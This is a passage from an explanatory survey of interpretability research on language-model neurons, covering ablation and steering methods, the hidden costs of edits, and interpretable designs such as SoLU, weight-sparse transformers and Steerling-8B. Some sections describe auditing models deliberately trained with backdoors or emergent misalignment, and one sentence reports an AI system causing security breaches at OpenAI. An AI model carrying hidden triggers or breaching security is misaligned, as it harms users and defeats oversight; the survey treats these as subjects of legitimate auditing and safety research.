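| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

These numbers are hundreds of times larger than the 200 neurons in the verb circuit, but the two tests measure different things. Preserving the probabilities of all possible next tokens, in any kind of text, takes far more neurons than choosing between "is" and "are" with the rest of the network held at its average activity.

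Neurons may also be unusually easy to read in mixture-of-experts models. *The Expert Strikes Back*, by Herbst, Wermter and Lee, used sparse probes to compare these models with ordinary ones. Neurons in the experts were consistently less polysemantic, and the difference grew as the router used a smaller share of the experts. Results from one mixture-of-experts model therefore can't show how readable neurons are in models without a router.

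### Modes, and a Colorado neuron that also handles tornadoes

Having few strong activations would not help much if each neuron's strong activations served many purposes. To check whether they do, Tigges and colleagues sorted each neuron's activations into modes by tracing a small subcircuit around the neuron for individual cases in which it fired, then grouping similar subcircuits.

For example, a passage about Denver and one about the Rocky Mountains belong to the same mode if, in both, similar earlier neurons activate the Colorado neuron and similar later neurons use its output.

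Most neurons had a single dominant mode, which fits the finding that short descriptions can predict a neuron's strong activations. When a neuron had several important modes, there were few enough for the researchers to describe.

The Colorado neuron's second mode, for tornadoes, is rare. Tornadoes are common on Colorado's eastern plains, so this mode may have developed from the main one.

A rare mode has little effect on an average, whatever its origin. Suppose 99 of every 100 strong activations concern Colorado and one concerns tornadoes, and ablating the neuron does equal damage each time. The Colorado mode then accounts for 99% of the neuron's measured importance. "Colorado" is a good summary of the neuron, but ablating the neuron would also affect some passages about tornadoes.

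The same problem affects the 2.9% figure. Activations that seem expendable on common text may be essential in situations that the test text rarely includes. testingthewaters suggests trying system prompts, which give a model its instructions before a conversation begins, and glitch tokens, which are rare tokens that make models behave strangely. Researchers could remove the weak activations and measure the rise in loss on each kind of text separately. A rise much larger than 2.9% on either kind would show that the model relies on those activations to process it.

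## Switching concept neurons off or on, and the damage to other abilities

Researchers who trace circuits ablate neurons to find out what those neurons do, then restore them. An engineer can use the same operations to change a model that people will use, for example to make it produce less hate speech. The engineer keeps the change, so any harm to the model's other abilities remains.

### Four ways to change a neuron

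Zero ablation sets a neuron's activation to 0, so the neuron adds nothing to the residual stream. Replacing its output vector with zeros has the same effect and makes the change permanent. Kavuri and colleagues did this to the ten neurons in GPT-2 large that their search linked most strongly to hate speech.

Mean ablation sets a neuron to its average activation instead of zero, which matters for neurons that are active most of the time. If a neuron's activation usually lies between 2 and 4, later layers have adapted to receiving about three times its output vector. Zero ablation removes this constant too, so some of the damage is unrelated to the concept. But the average can be a value the neuron never produces, such as 4 for a neuron that is at 8 on half of all tokens and at 0 on the rest.

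Neither zero ablation nor mean ablation is always better, so a finding is more convincing if it holds under both. Arora and colleagues used mean ablation for their circuits. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) compared the two in reward models, which score a language model's answers so that training can favour the better ones. Mean ablation gave more variable results, so the paper used zero ablation in its other experiments.

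Scaling multiplies the activation by a constant. A factor of 2 doubles the neuron's contribution, and a factor of −1 reverses it. *SafeNexus* (2026) uses scaling to strengthen neurons that support safe behaviour across several kinds of input, such as text and images. Scaling leaves an activation of zero unchanged, so a scaled neuron acts only where it would have fired anyway. This limits side effects, but it also means scaling can't switch on a silent neuron.

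To switch on a silent neuron, researchers add its output vector to the residual stream themselves:

new stream = old stream + c × output vector

The largest public collection of such experiments is the *Neuron Persona Library*. Its creators pushed each of the 442,368 MLP neurons in Qwen3-8B up and then down, one at a time, and asked the model "Who are you?" They first set c so that the push was 1.25 times the typical length of the residual stream at that layer, and tried a weaker push if the reply was incoherent.

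The model replied that it was someone or something other than an AI in 34,220 of the 884,736 cases (3.9%). With neuron 271 in layer 7 pushed upwards, for example, it said it was a smallpox virus. Another 4% of replies were off-topic.

These pushes are far stronger than the neurons' normal activity. If the residual stream has length 100 and the output vector has length 2, the first push equals an activation of 62.5, while the neuron might rarely exceed 5. The model gave 1.9 million replies, just over two per case, so the strongest push often made it incoherent. The result is also sensitive to small numerical differences. Of 580 clear personas, 536 appeared again in a rerun that grouped the prompts differently for processing.

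The library shows that one neuron's output vector can redirect a model, but not that neuron 271 stands for smallpox. The model answered only one question, and random vectors of the same length might produce strange personas just as often.

### Measuring the editing cost

The table shows a test with a random control, using invented numbers for an edit meant to remove politics as a topic:

| Test | Before | Politics neurons off | Same number of random neurons off |
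|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on political texts | 90% | 40% | 89% |
| Accuracy on sport and business texts | 90% | 84% | 89% |
| Loss on ordinary text | 2.00 | 2.06 | 2.01 |
| Average over general benchmarks | 65% | 64% | 65% |

The edit lowers accuracy on political texts by 50 points, 49 more than random ablation does. It also lowers accuracy on other topics by 6 points, 5 more than random ablation. The benchmark average hardly changes, but the rise in loss is equivalent, by the 2020 scaling formula, to losing about 40% of the training compute. Reporting only the first and last rows would make the edit appear to do almost no damage to other abilities.

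Comparing against an equal number of random neurons is a weak control, because a few neurons matter enormously whatever the topic. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) searched 21 models for such neurons, though it defined neurons much more broadly than the MLP units discussed here. Switching off three of them in Gemma-7B raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 9.98 to 6.25 × 10²¹, which is a loss of about 50. Guessing uniformly among the model's roughly 256,000 tokens would give a loss of only about 12.5, so the damaged model was confidently predicting the wrong tokens.

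If a search for politics neurons picks up one of these critical neurons, the edit will do great damage unrelated to politics. A random sample of the same size will almost never contain one, so the comparison will make the politics neurons look uniquely important.

Better controls match the chosen neurons more closely. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026), which studies a similar group of "keystone" neurons, compared them with random neurons from the same type of component and with neurons that have unusually large weights. Switching off the random neurons did far less damage than switching off the keystone neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it took switching off nearly 10% of all neurons, chosen at random, to reduce accuracy to zero on all four benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, mathematics and programming.

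The cleanest control compares two outcomes on the same input. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) did this with a transformer that solves Sudoku puzzles. On 1,000 boards where two cells each had only one possible digit, it mean-ablated the neurons linked to one of them. The score of the correct digit for that cell fell by 11.4, and its probability by 0.59. The score of the correct digit for the other cell rose by 0.66. General damage to the model would have lowered both scores, so these neurons are clearly specific to one cell. Few concepts in ordinary text allow such a neat comparison, although a sentence that mentions both a senator and a footballer comes close.

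Researchers can also vary the size of an edit. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) switched off parts of models to test whether their activity would still predict activity in human brains. The main ablation also raised perplexity enormously, so the predictions might have worsened partly because the model was damaged in general. The paper recommends ablating different percentages and comparing edits that harm general performance equally.

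In an earlier study, Anthropic steered 29 learned features related to social biases and tested each with two evaluations of bias and two of general capability. Within a certain range of strengths, steering changed the model's behaviour without harming its capabilities. Beyond that range, capabilities fell and the model sometimes became unusable. The same test suits neurons, but testing at a single strength can't show how close an edit is to the point where the damage begins.

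### NeuronLens: editing only part of a neuron's range

Switching a neuron off removes it for every concept it responds to. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a narrower edit, NeuronLens, which changes a neuron only when its value is typical of the target concept. The paper's "neurons" are entries of the hidden state in a model's next-to-last layer, so the results are about the residual stream, not MLP neurons.

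The method needs texts that people have already sorted into classes, such as sports news and business news:

1. Run the texts through the model and record the value of every entry, separately for each class.
2. For the class to erase, select the entries with the highest activations. Haider and colleagues selected half of the entries in BERT and GPT-2, and 30% in Llama-3.2-3B.
3. For each selected entry, calculate the average μ and the standard deviation σ over the texts in that class.
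4. While the model runs, set the entry to zero if its value lies between μ − 2.5σ and μ + 2.5σ. Otherwise leave it alone.

If an entry's values for a class follow a bell curve, this range covers nearly 99% of them. Haider and colleagues found that 94–100% of entries in GPT-2 had values close to a bell curve across five datasets.

The narrower edit helps more when the concepts' average values are further apart. If the target concept has an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, the edit's range is 1.5 to 6.5. A second concept with an average of 8 and the same standard deviation has values in this range only about 7% of the time, so the edit usually leaves it unchanged. If the second concept's average is 5 instead, its values fall in the range 93% of the time, and the edit is hardly better than switching the entry off.

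Both situations occur in GPT-2. On a set of news articles, entry 480 had partly separate ranges for each topic, while the ranges of entry 675 overlapped completely. Many entries also matter to more than one class. In film reviews, the top 30% of entries for the positive class and the top 30% for the negative class overlapped by more than 60%, whereas two random selections of that size would overlap by about 30%.

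The table gives the average fall in accuracy, in percentage points, when Haider and colleagues erased one class at a time. DBPedia contains encyclopedia entries in 14 classes, AG-News contains news, and Emotions contains short messages that express different feelings.

| Model and dataset | Target class, whole entry off | Target class, range only | Other classes, whole entry off | Other classes, range only |
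|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, DBPedia | 2.8 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-2, AG-News | 87.1 | 84.9 | 15.5 | 6.3 |
| GPT-2, Emotions | 73.5 | 73.7 | 10.3 | 4.4 |
| GPT-2, DBPedia | 81.0 | 78.2 | 15.4 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AG-News | 93.4 | 93.5 | 66.0 | 48.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Emotions | 79.5 | 79.7 | 69.6 | 59.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, DBPedia | 99.2 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 66.3 |

With GPT-2 on DBPedia, the range edit erased the target class almost as well as the full edit and did about a tenth as much damage to the other classes.

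Llama-3.2-3B shows the biggest improvement in points when the range edit replaces switching off whole entries, but it is still badly damaged. Its accuracy on the DBPedia classes that the edit should have spared fell from 100% to about 9% with whole entries off and to 34% with the range edit. Haider and colleagues suggest that Llama was more vulnerable because they hadn't fine-tuned it for these tasks, as they had the other models. Neither edit erased the class from BERT, which became much less confident but still usually chose the right answer.

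Haider and colleagues write that the range edit protects other classes better in all settings, but some of their figures conflict with this. On AG-News, GPT-2's confidence on the other classes fell by 22.3 points with the range edit and by 16.3 when whole entries were switched off. Most of the difference comes from two of the four classes. When they erased the last class, confidence on the others fell by 51.0 points with the range edit and by 3.7 with whole entries off. The figures for film reviews are also identical for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B in every column, which suggests a copying mistake.

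The sharp cutoff is another weakness. In the example above, a value of 6.4 becomes 0 while 6.6 stays as it is. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues avoided this in their later work on SAEs by weakening activations gradually.

NeuronLens might work less well on MLP neurons. Many are close to zero on most tokens, and Tigges and colleagues found that they have most of their influence at their highest and lowest values. Their values are therefore unlikely to follow a bell curve, and the range for one concept could include the near-zero values that all concepts share. The experiments also test only classification, so they don't measure how either edit affects the loss on ordinary text.

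### Neurons that several abilities share

When two abilities depend on the same neurons, choosing neurons more carefully can't stop an edit for one ability from damaging the other. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) identified about 5% of a model's neurons as safety neurons, by comparing activations and then copying them from one version of the model into another. These neurons overlapped considerably with the ones that mattered most for helpfulness. Activating the shared neurons as helpfulness training does made the model less safe, and activating them as safety training does made it less helpful. The neurons for other abilities, such as reasoning, were distinct, so a safety edit may do much less damage to some abilities than to others.

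*Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (2026) found that different tasks also share many of their most important neurons. When it removed the shared neurons from each task's top 100 and replaced them with the next-ranked neurons, the selection shifted from the later half of the model towards the earlier layers. Removing shared neurons is a simple precaution before an edit, because a neuron that ranks highly for politics, cookery and algebra probably does something more general than politics. The same problem affects the political neurons that Zhang and colleagues selected.

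The same paper warns against measuring only the answer that an edit is supposed to promote. An edit might raise the probability of the correct option from 0.40 to 0.45 but also raise that of a wrong option from 0.30 to 0.44, which would shrink the correct option's lead from 0.10 to 0.01.

Kavuri and colleagues tested their hate-speech edit by measuring how well the model could still predict the last word of ten hateful sentences. Without ordinary sentences for comparison, a drop in accuracy on the hateful sentences wouldn't show that the damage is specific to hate speech.

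### Detecting a concept and changing it

The best neurons for recognising a concept may be the wrong ones to edit, because the model may not use their output.

Drechsel and Herbold (2026), in *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, compared the two goals on 15 tasks and ten language models. The tasks included telling languages apart, telling singular from plural, and recognising gender or emotion. The researchers built a direction for each concept in several ways. One was to average the difference in activations between matched examples, such as the same sentence ending in "he" or "she". Another was to average the difference in the gradients of the model's loss.

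Drechsel and Herbold found that activation differences were best for detection and gradients were best for changing the model's behaviour. They studied directions rather than single neurons, but their result supports using activations to find candidate neurons and gradients or test ablations to choose which ones to edit.

Descriptions can mislead in the same way. *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* (Goel, Kauvar and Turner, 2026) gives an example of two learned features that both fire on the word "green", promote green-related tokens, and are active when a model answers a question about the colour of grass. Inhibiting one changes the answer to "Red", while inhibiting the other has no effect. The second feature turned out to handle colour codes. Inhibiting it made the model give the code for blue when asked for the code for green.

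To see whether this holds more widely, they collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer, and a Claude model ranked the features by how likely they were to be that one. A perfect score was 0, and random guessing averages 0.5. Claude scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts that activate each feature, 0.381 when it also saw which later features each one influences, and 0.355 when it saw the promoted tokens as well. All of these scores are poor, so a trial edit is still much more reliable than a description. The researchers expect the approach to extend to any component with a vector in the residual stream, which would include neurons.

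### Neurons as ready-made tools

Probes and trained steering vectors need labelled examples, and SAEs need a separate training run. Shone and Dunlap asked whether a model's own neurons could be used for the same purposes without labelled examples or a separate training run. In open-weight models, a Claude agent or a simple similarity search picked neurons for a given purpose, using their top-activating passages, automated descriptions and J-lens readings.

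These neurons usually detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search but worse than trained classifiers. Steering by adding the neurons' output vectors worked about as well as the trained methods. These results are compatible because detection uses a neuron's activation, while steering uses only its output vector. The results suggest that neurons are most attractive when no labelled examples of a concept are available.

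Trained steering vectors can damage a model's other abilities, so a neuron that steers equally well might do similar damage. A user would still have to run the tests in the table above.

Shone and Dunlap also used neurons to audit fine-tuned models. Each neuron in a fine-tuned model has a counterpart in the original, so an auditor can compare the pairs and look for revealing changes. For example, if a neuron that promoted insults in the original model has a larger output after fine-tuning, the auditor has a reason to investigate further.

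They tried this on models that researchers had deliberately trained to have a hidden problem:

- backdoors, where a trigger in the prompt sets off a behaviour that otherwise stays hidden
- emergent misalignment, where training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general
- subliminal learning, where a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs although these seem to have nothing to do with it

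The neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours, and Shone and Dunlap built methods that find them from the weights. They also found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already had, so descriptions of the original model's neurons should remain useful for the fine-tuned model. The methods need access to the original model, though, and an auditor of a real system wouldn't know in advance whether there was anything to find.

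A second case study found that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

### What an unchanged benchmark average can hide

Many papers claim that an edit is harmless because a benchmark average stays about the same. Like average loss, this average can hide damage to a narrow skill. On a benchmark with 1,000 questions, 20 on each of 50 subjects, an edit that reduces the correct answers in one subject from 16 to 4 lowers the average by only 1.2 percentage points. Most readers would dismiss that drop as noise, and small gains in other subjects could cancel it. Reporting each subject separately would reveal the damage, but only for subjects that the benchmark includes.

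Long outputs are also more fragile than short ones, because the risk of a mistake builds up with each token, as it does with each step of reasoning. Many benchmarks require only the letter of one option, so the edited model has to get just one token right. Adding the same steering vector at every token is especially risky in long outputs, because the model continues from text that the steering has already altered. A test of steering should therefore include long answers, code that has to run, and conversations with several turns.

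Backup neurons can hide damage even from thorough testing. When researchers ablate some neurons, others may change their activations and make up for part of the loss, an effect called self-repair. The ablated neurons then seem less important than they were. The six neurons that make a model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an" back one another up in a similar way.

*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) describes a procedure for finding such backups in models that process both images and text. It first sorts requests by the model's response, into harmful ones the model refused and safe ones it answered. It then finds neurons that distinguish the two groups, tests whether they influence the model's behaviour, ablates them and searches again. Later rounds can reveal neurons that self-repair hid in the first round.

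If an engineer ablates the neurons for an unwanted behaviour, backup neurons may preserve it, perhaps only on inputs that the tests don't cover. Backups can also hide damage to abilities that the engineer wants to keep. Suppose two groups of neurons can each do arithmetic with dates, and two separate edits each remove one group. Either edit alone leaves every benchmark unchanged because the remaining group takes over, but a model with both edits can no longer work with dates. Engineers who plan several edits therefore need to test them together.

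### Work inside AI companies

AI companies have published much more about using interpretability to inspect models than about editing neurons in them. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how models work and now concentrates on research that could help safety now or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring a model's internal activity and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading their text reveals less.

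OpenAI's interest in neurons is more recent. Its leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, also in The Information, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

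On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced a first round of "embedded assessments", in which staff from outside organisations work within the company to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce as the assessors. Their role in inspecting models isn't evidence that OpenAI edits concept neurons in the models it sells.

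Transluce is one of the other assessors, and its terms suggest how much the public may learn, though Goodfire's may differ. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot from early December with access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce takes no payment and controls its own report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove non-public information, and it can't publish results about internal-only models. An OpenAI board committee will receive the full version.

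Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the programme falls short of Altman's September pledge to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Transluce likewise says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

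## Building networks whose neurons carry single concepts

Engineers who edit a finished model have to work with the neurons that training produced, including ones that several abilities share. Some researchers instead change the network's design or training so that each part is more likely to represent a single concept. Any loss of capability is then harder to measure, because there is no original model to compare against and researchers have to train an ordinary one. The result depends on whether they match the two models by number of weights, training data or computing power.

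### Softmax Linear Units

Language models in 2022 often used an activation function called GeLU, which is close to x × sigmoid(1.7x). The sigmoid function converts any number into one between 0 and 1, so GeLU treats each neuron separately. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the sigmoid with softmax, which makes the neurons in a layer compete:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

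Softmax gives each neuron a share of a total of 1, and the neurons with the largest inputs get most of it. With four neurons, the effect is as follows:

| Inputs | Activations after SoLU |
|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 3.8, 0, 0, 0 |
| 4, 1, 4, 1 | 1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |

A concept that has its own neuron passes through almost unchanged, while one spread evenly over four neurons shrinks to a quarter of its size. Training therefore favors putting each concept in one neuron.

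With SoLU alone, models performed like ordinary models 30–50% smaller, and the loss was greater in larger models. Elhage and colleagues removed this loss by adding a LayerNorm, a step that subtracts the average from a list of numbers and divides the result by the standard deviation. Models with both SoLU and the LayerNorm, ranging from 10 million to 50 billion weights, performed like ordinary models 0.95 to 1.05 times their size. The SoLU and ordinary models had the same architecture and training settings, and SoLU slowed training by less than 1%, so the comparison is fair on weights, data and compute. Benchmark results were also similar overall, although SoLU seemed to help with arithmetic and hurt on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge.

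To measure readability, some of the researchers examined 60 neurons from each model without knowing which model each neuron came from. They spent a minute or two on each one and called it interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to about 60%. In the 64-layer, 50-billion-weight model, the share rose only from 33% to 42%. That is a difference of about five neurons out of 60, which could easily be due to chance.

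Elhage and colleagues also found signs that the LayerNorm was hiding other features. The table follows two concepts through the layer, one with its own neuron and one spread over two neurons:

| | Concept in one neuron | Concept spread over two neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| After SoLU | 3.79, 0, 0, 0 | 0.37, 0.37, 0, 0 |
| After LayerNorm | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |

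The researchers read the activations before the LayerNorm, where the second concept looks about ten times weaker than the first. But later layers receive the second concept at more than half the first one's strength. SoLU may therefore have made some concepts easier to read by obscuring others.

They later became more pessimistic about their readability test, because top-activating examples only show whether a neuron has a single meaning when it fires strongly. This matters especially for SoLU, which pushes some concepts into strong activations and can leave others in weak ones.

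### Weight-sparse transformers

Unlike SoLU, which changes how neurons compete, OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers limit how neurons connect. A neuron with few connections can't easily spread a concept over many entries of the residual stream. After every training step, Gao and colleagues set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They began with a dense model, in which nearly all weights are nonzero, and gradually reduced the number they kept over the first half of training. They also kept only about a quarter of the activations nonzero.

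They tested the models on 20 simple tasks that each offer two ways to continue some Python code. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task with every other node fixed at its average activation. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task uses two neurons in the first MLP layer. One is positive for both kinds of opening mark, and the other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

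Another circuit counts how deeply lists are nested inside one another. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, so the researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The model made this error, and so did dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting how a model will behave on new inputs is much better evidence of understanding it than giving a plausible description of its behavior on inputs already studied.

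Some neurons in the circuits responded to a single concept across all the training data, but others did not, especially in circuits for harder tasks. Gao and colleagues suggest that a small amount of superposition might be fundamentally useful to a model. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) looked at single weights instead of neurons and found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models could be interpreted individually, far more than in dense models such as Pythia-70m.

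The trade-off with capability depends on what the researchers held fixed:

| Change | Loss | Circuits |
|---|---|---|
| More zeros, same total number of weights | Worse | Smaller |
| Wider model, same number of nonzero weights | Better | Smaller |
| More training data | Better | Generally larger |

Making the model wider improves both, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Sparse models also need far more computing power than dense ones, partly because of the hardware. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 989 trillion operations per second when it multiplies solid blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion on its other circuits, and scattered weights don't form solid blocks. Better software would help, but Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models to ever be as efficient as dense ones.

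They therefore also tried using a sparse model to explain a dense one. They took a finished dense model and trained only a new sparse model and a set of "bridges", which translate activations between the two models at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. The dense model keeps its full capability, but the results are preliminary, and the sparse model is still a replacement that may not work the same way as the dense one.

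### Steerling-8B and its concept layer

A less demanding option is to leave most of the network alone and make only its last step readable. In a concept bottleneck model, the network first estimates how strongly each concept in a list is present, and a simple formula then turns these estimates into the answer. The design began with classification, where a short list of concepts may be enough, but a language model would likely need a much longer list because it has to deal with everything people write about.

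The largest such model described here is Steerling-8B, built by the company Guide Labs. It has 8 billion weights and about 33,000 named concepts, according to the company's *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. The concepts include broad themes such as politics, narrower topics such as state elections, and details such as counting ranked-choice ballots. An automatic annotator labelled more than a trillion tokens of training text with these concepts. Steerling is a diffusion model, which learns to fill in masked tokens in blocks instead of always predicting the next one.

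Just before the unembedding matrix, a concept module splits the model's final vector h into three parts:

h = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

The module multiplies each named concept's learned vector by a number between 0 and 1 that represents how strongly the concept is present. Unnamed concepts work the same way, but the model discovers them itself. Because the last step is linear, any token's score is exactly the sum of the contributions from the named concepts, the unnamed concepts and the remainder. For example, if "senator" has a score of 5.0, politics might contribute 2.1, all other concepts 2.3 and the remainder 0.6.

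The labels apply to passages, not to single tokens, so the model also has to learn where in a passage a concept occurs. It combines its estimates for the individual tokens:

probability that the passage contains the concept = 1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)…(1 − kₙ)

If the estimates for politics on three tokens are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the result is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2, or about 0.84. Training pushes this value up when the passage has the label and down when it doesn't. Other training terms encourage the unnamed concepts to cover what the named ones miss, without overlap.

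The training also has to prevent leakage, in which a concept carries information beyond what its name describes. For instance, a "sports" value might vary with gender if this helped the model predict words. Early in training, Guide Labs therefore often replaced the model's estimates with values based on the labels.

The three parts always add up to h, so splitting the vector can't by itself make a finished model's predictions worse. The same is true of a sparse autoencoder when researchers add its error back in. Any loss of capability must come from training, which adds loss terms that compete with prediction and randomly drops the remainder so that the model doesn't rely on it. Because the remainder supplies whatever the concepts miss, a good benchmark score doesn't show that the predictions depend much on the concepts.

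Guide Labs reports in *Steerling-8B*, its announcement of the model, that the concept module accounts for over 84% of the contribution to each token. Guide Labs' measure includes the unnamed concepts, so concepts with human-readable names could account for a much smaller share. Guide Labs doesn't claim that people can understand the rest of the network, including its neurons.

The module makes some edits simpler because users can strengthen or weaken a concept's vector directly. When Guide Labs subtracted a concept for publishing, words such as "ISBN" and "Penguin" became less likely, but unrelated words such as "problem" unexpectedly became more likely because their vectors pointed the opposite way. Guide Labs fixed this by changing only the scores of words that the concept promotes.

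### What the concept layer costs

At 8 billion weights, Steerling was compared with other organisations' models. It scored higher on average than LLaMA2-7B and Deepseek-7B, although it used less compute. Its average was also within about 10% of those of a wider set of open models that used roughly 2 to 16 times more compute. These models also differ from Steerling in training data and architecture, so the comparison can't isolate the concept module's effect on capability. For example, Meta released LLaMA 2 in 2023, so better data could explain part of Steerling's advantage over it.

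Guide Labs ran a better test on a series of smaller models. It trained next-token and diffusion models, each with and without the module, with compute varying over a thousandfold range. The module shifted the scaling exponents by a small, fixed amount, and Guide Labs concluded that the loss in performance from interpretability doesn't grow with scale.

If these exponents describe how fast the loss falls, that conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose the part of the loss that training can reduce is proportional to compute to the power −0.050 without the module and −0.048 with it. For every thousandfold increase in compute, the ratio of the compute the concept model needs to the compute the ordinary model needs for the same loss grows by a factor of about 1.33. If the exponents instead describe how best to divide compute between model size and data, they are little help in measuring how much the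 module degrades performance. Comparing the losses directly at each level of compute would be clearer.

Guide Labs also used the small models to predict Steerling's loss and was off by at most 0.11. By the 2020 scaling formula, an error of that size for an ordinary language model with a loss of 2.5 is equivalent to about a twofold difference in compute. The prediction is too imprecise to rule out a substantial drop in capability at 8 billion weights. The module itself adds little compute, since it makes up only 4% of the model's weights.

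### Prototypes from the training data

*Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduces PRISM, a design that doesn't need labels. It replaces named concepts with prototypes, learned vectors that stay close to groups of training examples. At each position, PRISM finds the few prototypes most similar to the model's final vector and adds up their contributions to the token scores. As in Steerling, a remainder covers what the prototypes don't.

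Two extra training terms keep the prototypes close to real text. One pulls every prototype towards the most similar token position in the current batch of training text, and the other pulls every position towards its most similar prototype. A language model then names each prototype based on its top tokens and the texts that activate it.

A small model trained on children's stories predicted "help", "glue", "love" and "patience" among the likely next words after "Timmy learned that even if something breaks, it can be fixed with a little". A user can see which prototypes support each word and which training texts are closest to those prototypes. Suppressing a prototype makes the words it supports less likely.

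Ley and colleagues compared PRISM with matched dense models of 130 million to 1.6 billion weights, trained on up to 50 billion tokens. PRISM's average benchmark accuracy was higher or at most 2.5 percentage points lower. A 2.5-point drop could be larger than it sounds, because small models often score not far above chance. For example, if an ordinary model scores 45% on four-option questions, it is 20 points above guessing, and losing 2.5 points removes an eighth of that margin.

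The researchers could also raise accuracy by about three points by adjusting the prototypes' strengths after training. This gain can't be counted against the loss in accuracy unless the ordinary model receives a similar adjustment. Adding prototypes to an already trained model also worked, but training them with the network from the start gave the cleanest results.

### Sending training data to chosen neurons

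SoLU and weight sparsity leave it to training to decide which neuron gets which concept. Gradient routing lets developers decide in advance. Normally, every training text can change every weight. Gradient routing multiplies each change by a mask that depends on the text:

change in weight = −learning rate × mask × gradient

Suppose a developer reserves 100 neurons for politics. On political texts, the mask is 1 for the weights of those neurons and 0 for all other weights, so training on these texts updates only those neurons' weights. The model still uses the whole network to make predictions. After training, ablating the 100 neurons should remove much of what the model learned about politics.

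Cloud and colleagues introduced the method in *Gradient Routing* (2024). They found that it could confine an ability to the chosen part of a network even when they labelled only some of the relevant data. This matters because no one can label every political sentence in a large corpus. Partial labelling may be enough because, once the reserved neurons handle a topic, they are also active on unlabelled texts about it and learn from those as well.

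The restriction can waste training data. Political articles also teach a model grammar, geography and arithmetic, and a strict mask lets only the reserved neurons learn these things from them. The model may then need those neurons for more than politics. A fair evaluation compares the model before ablation with an ordinary one trained on the same data, to measure how much capability the restriction lost. It also compares the ablated model with one that never saw the political texts, since the aim was to remove what they taught.

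### Splitting neurons without changing the output

Unlike these methods, *DUNE* works on a finished network and doesn't retrain it. It replaces a neuron that has several meanings with subunits whose activations add up to the original. The procedure has four steps:

1. Find the inputs that activate the neuron most.
2. For each one, calculate how much every unit in the previous layer contributed, by multiplying that unit's activation by the weight that connects it to the neuron.
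3. Group inputs with similar patterns of contributions. Each group should correspond to one concept.
4. Give each group its own subunit and divide the neuron's incoming weights among them. A subunit gets the whole of a weight that matters mainly to its own group, and all the subunits share a weight equally if no group clearly dominates.

For example, suppose a neuron responds to both dogs and violins and has three incoming weights:

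| | First weight | Second weight | Third weight | Activation on a dog picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original neuron | 2 | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| Dog subunit | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 9 |
| Violin subunit | 0 | 3 | 0.5 | 1 |

On the dog picture, the three units in the previous layer have activations of 4, 0 and 2. The original neuron computes 2 × 4 + 3 × 0 + 1 × 2, which is 10, and the subunits produce 9 and 1. The network adds the subunits' outputs before applying the activation function, so later layers receive exactly the same input as before.

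The main test used DINOv2, a vision transformer from Meta, on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Coherence measures how similar the images that most activate a unit are to each other. The last column is the correlation between a unit's actual activations on new images and the activations predicted from a single concept.

| Units | Classification accuracy | Coherence (0–100) | Correlation |
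|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 84.3% | 36.2 | 0.10 |
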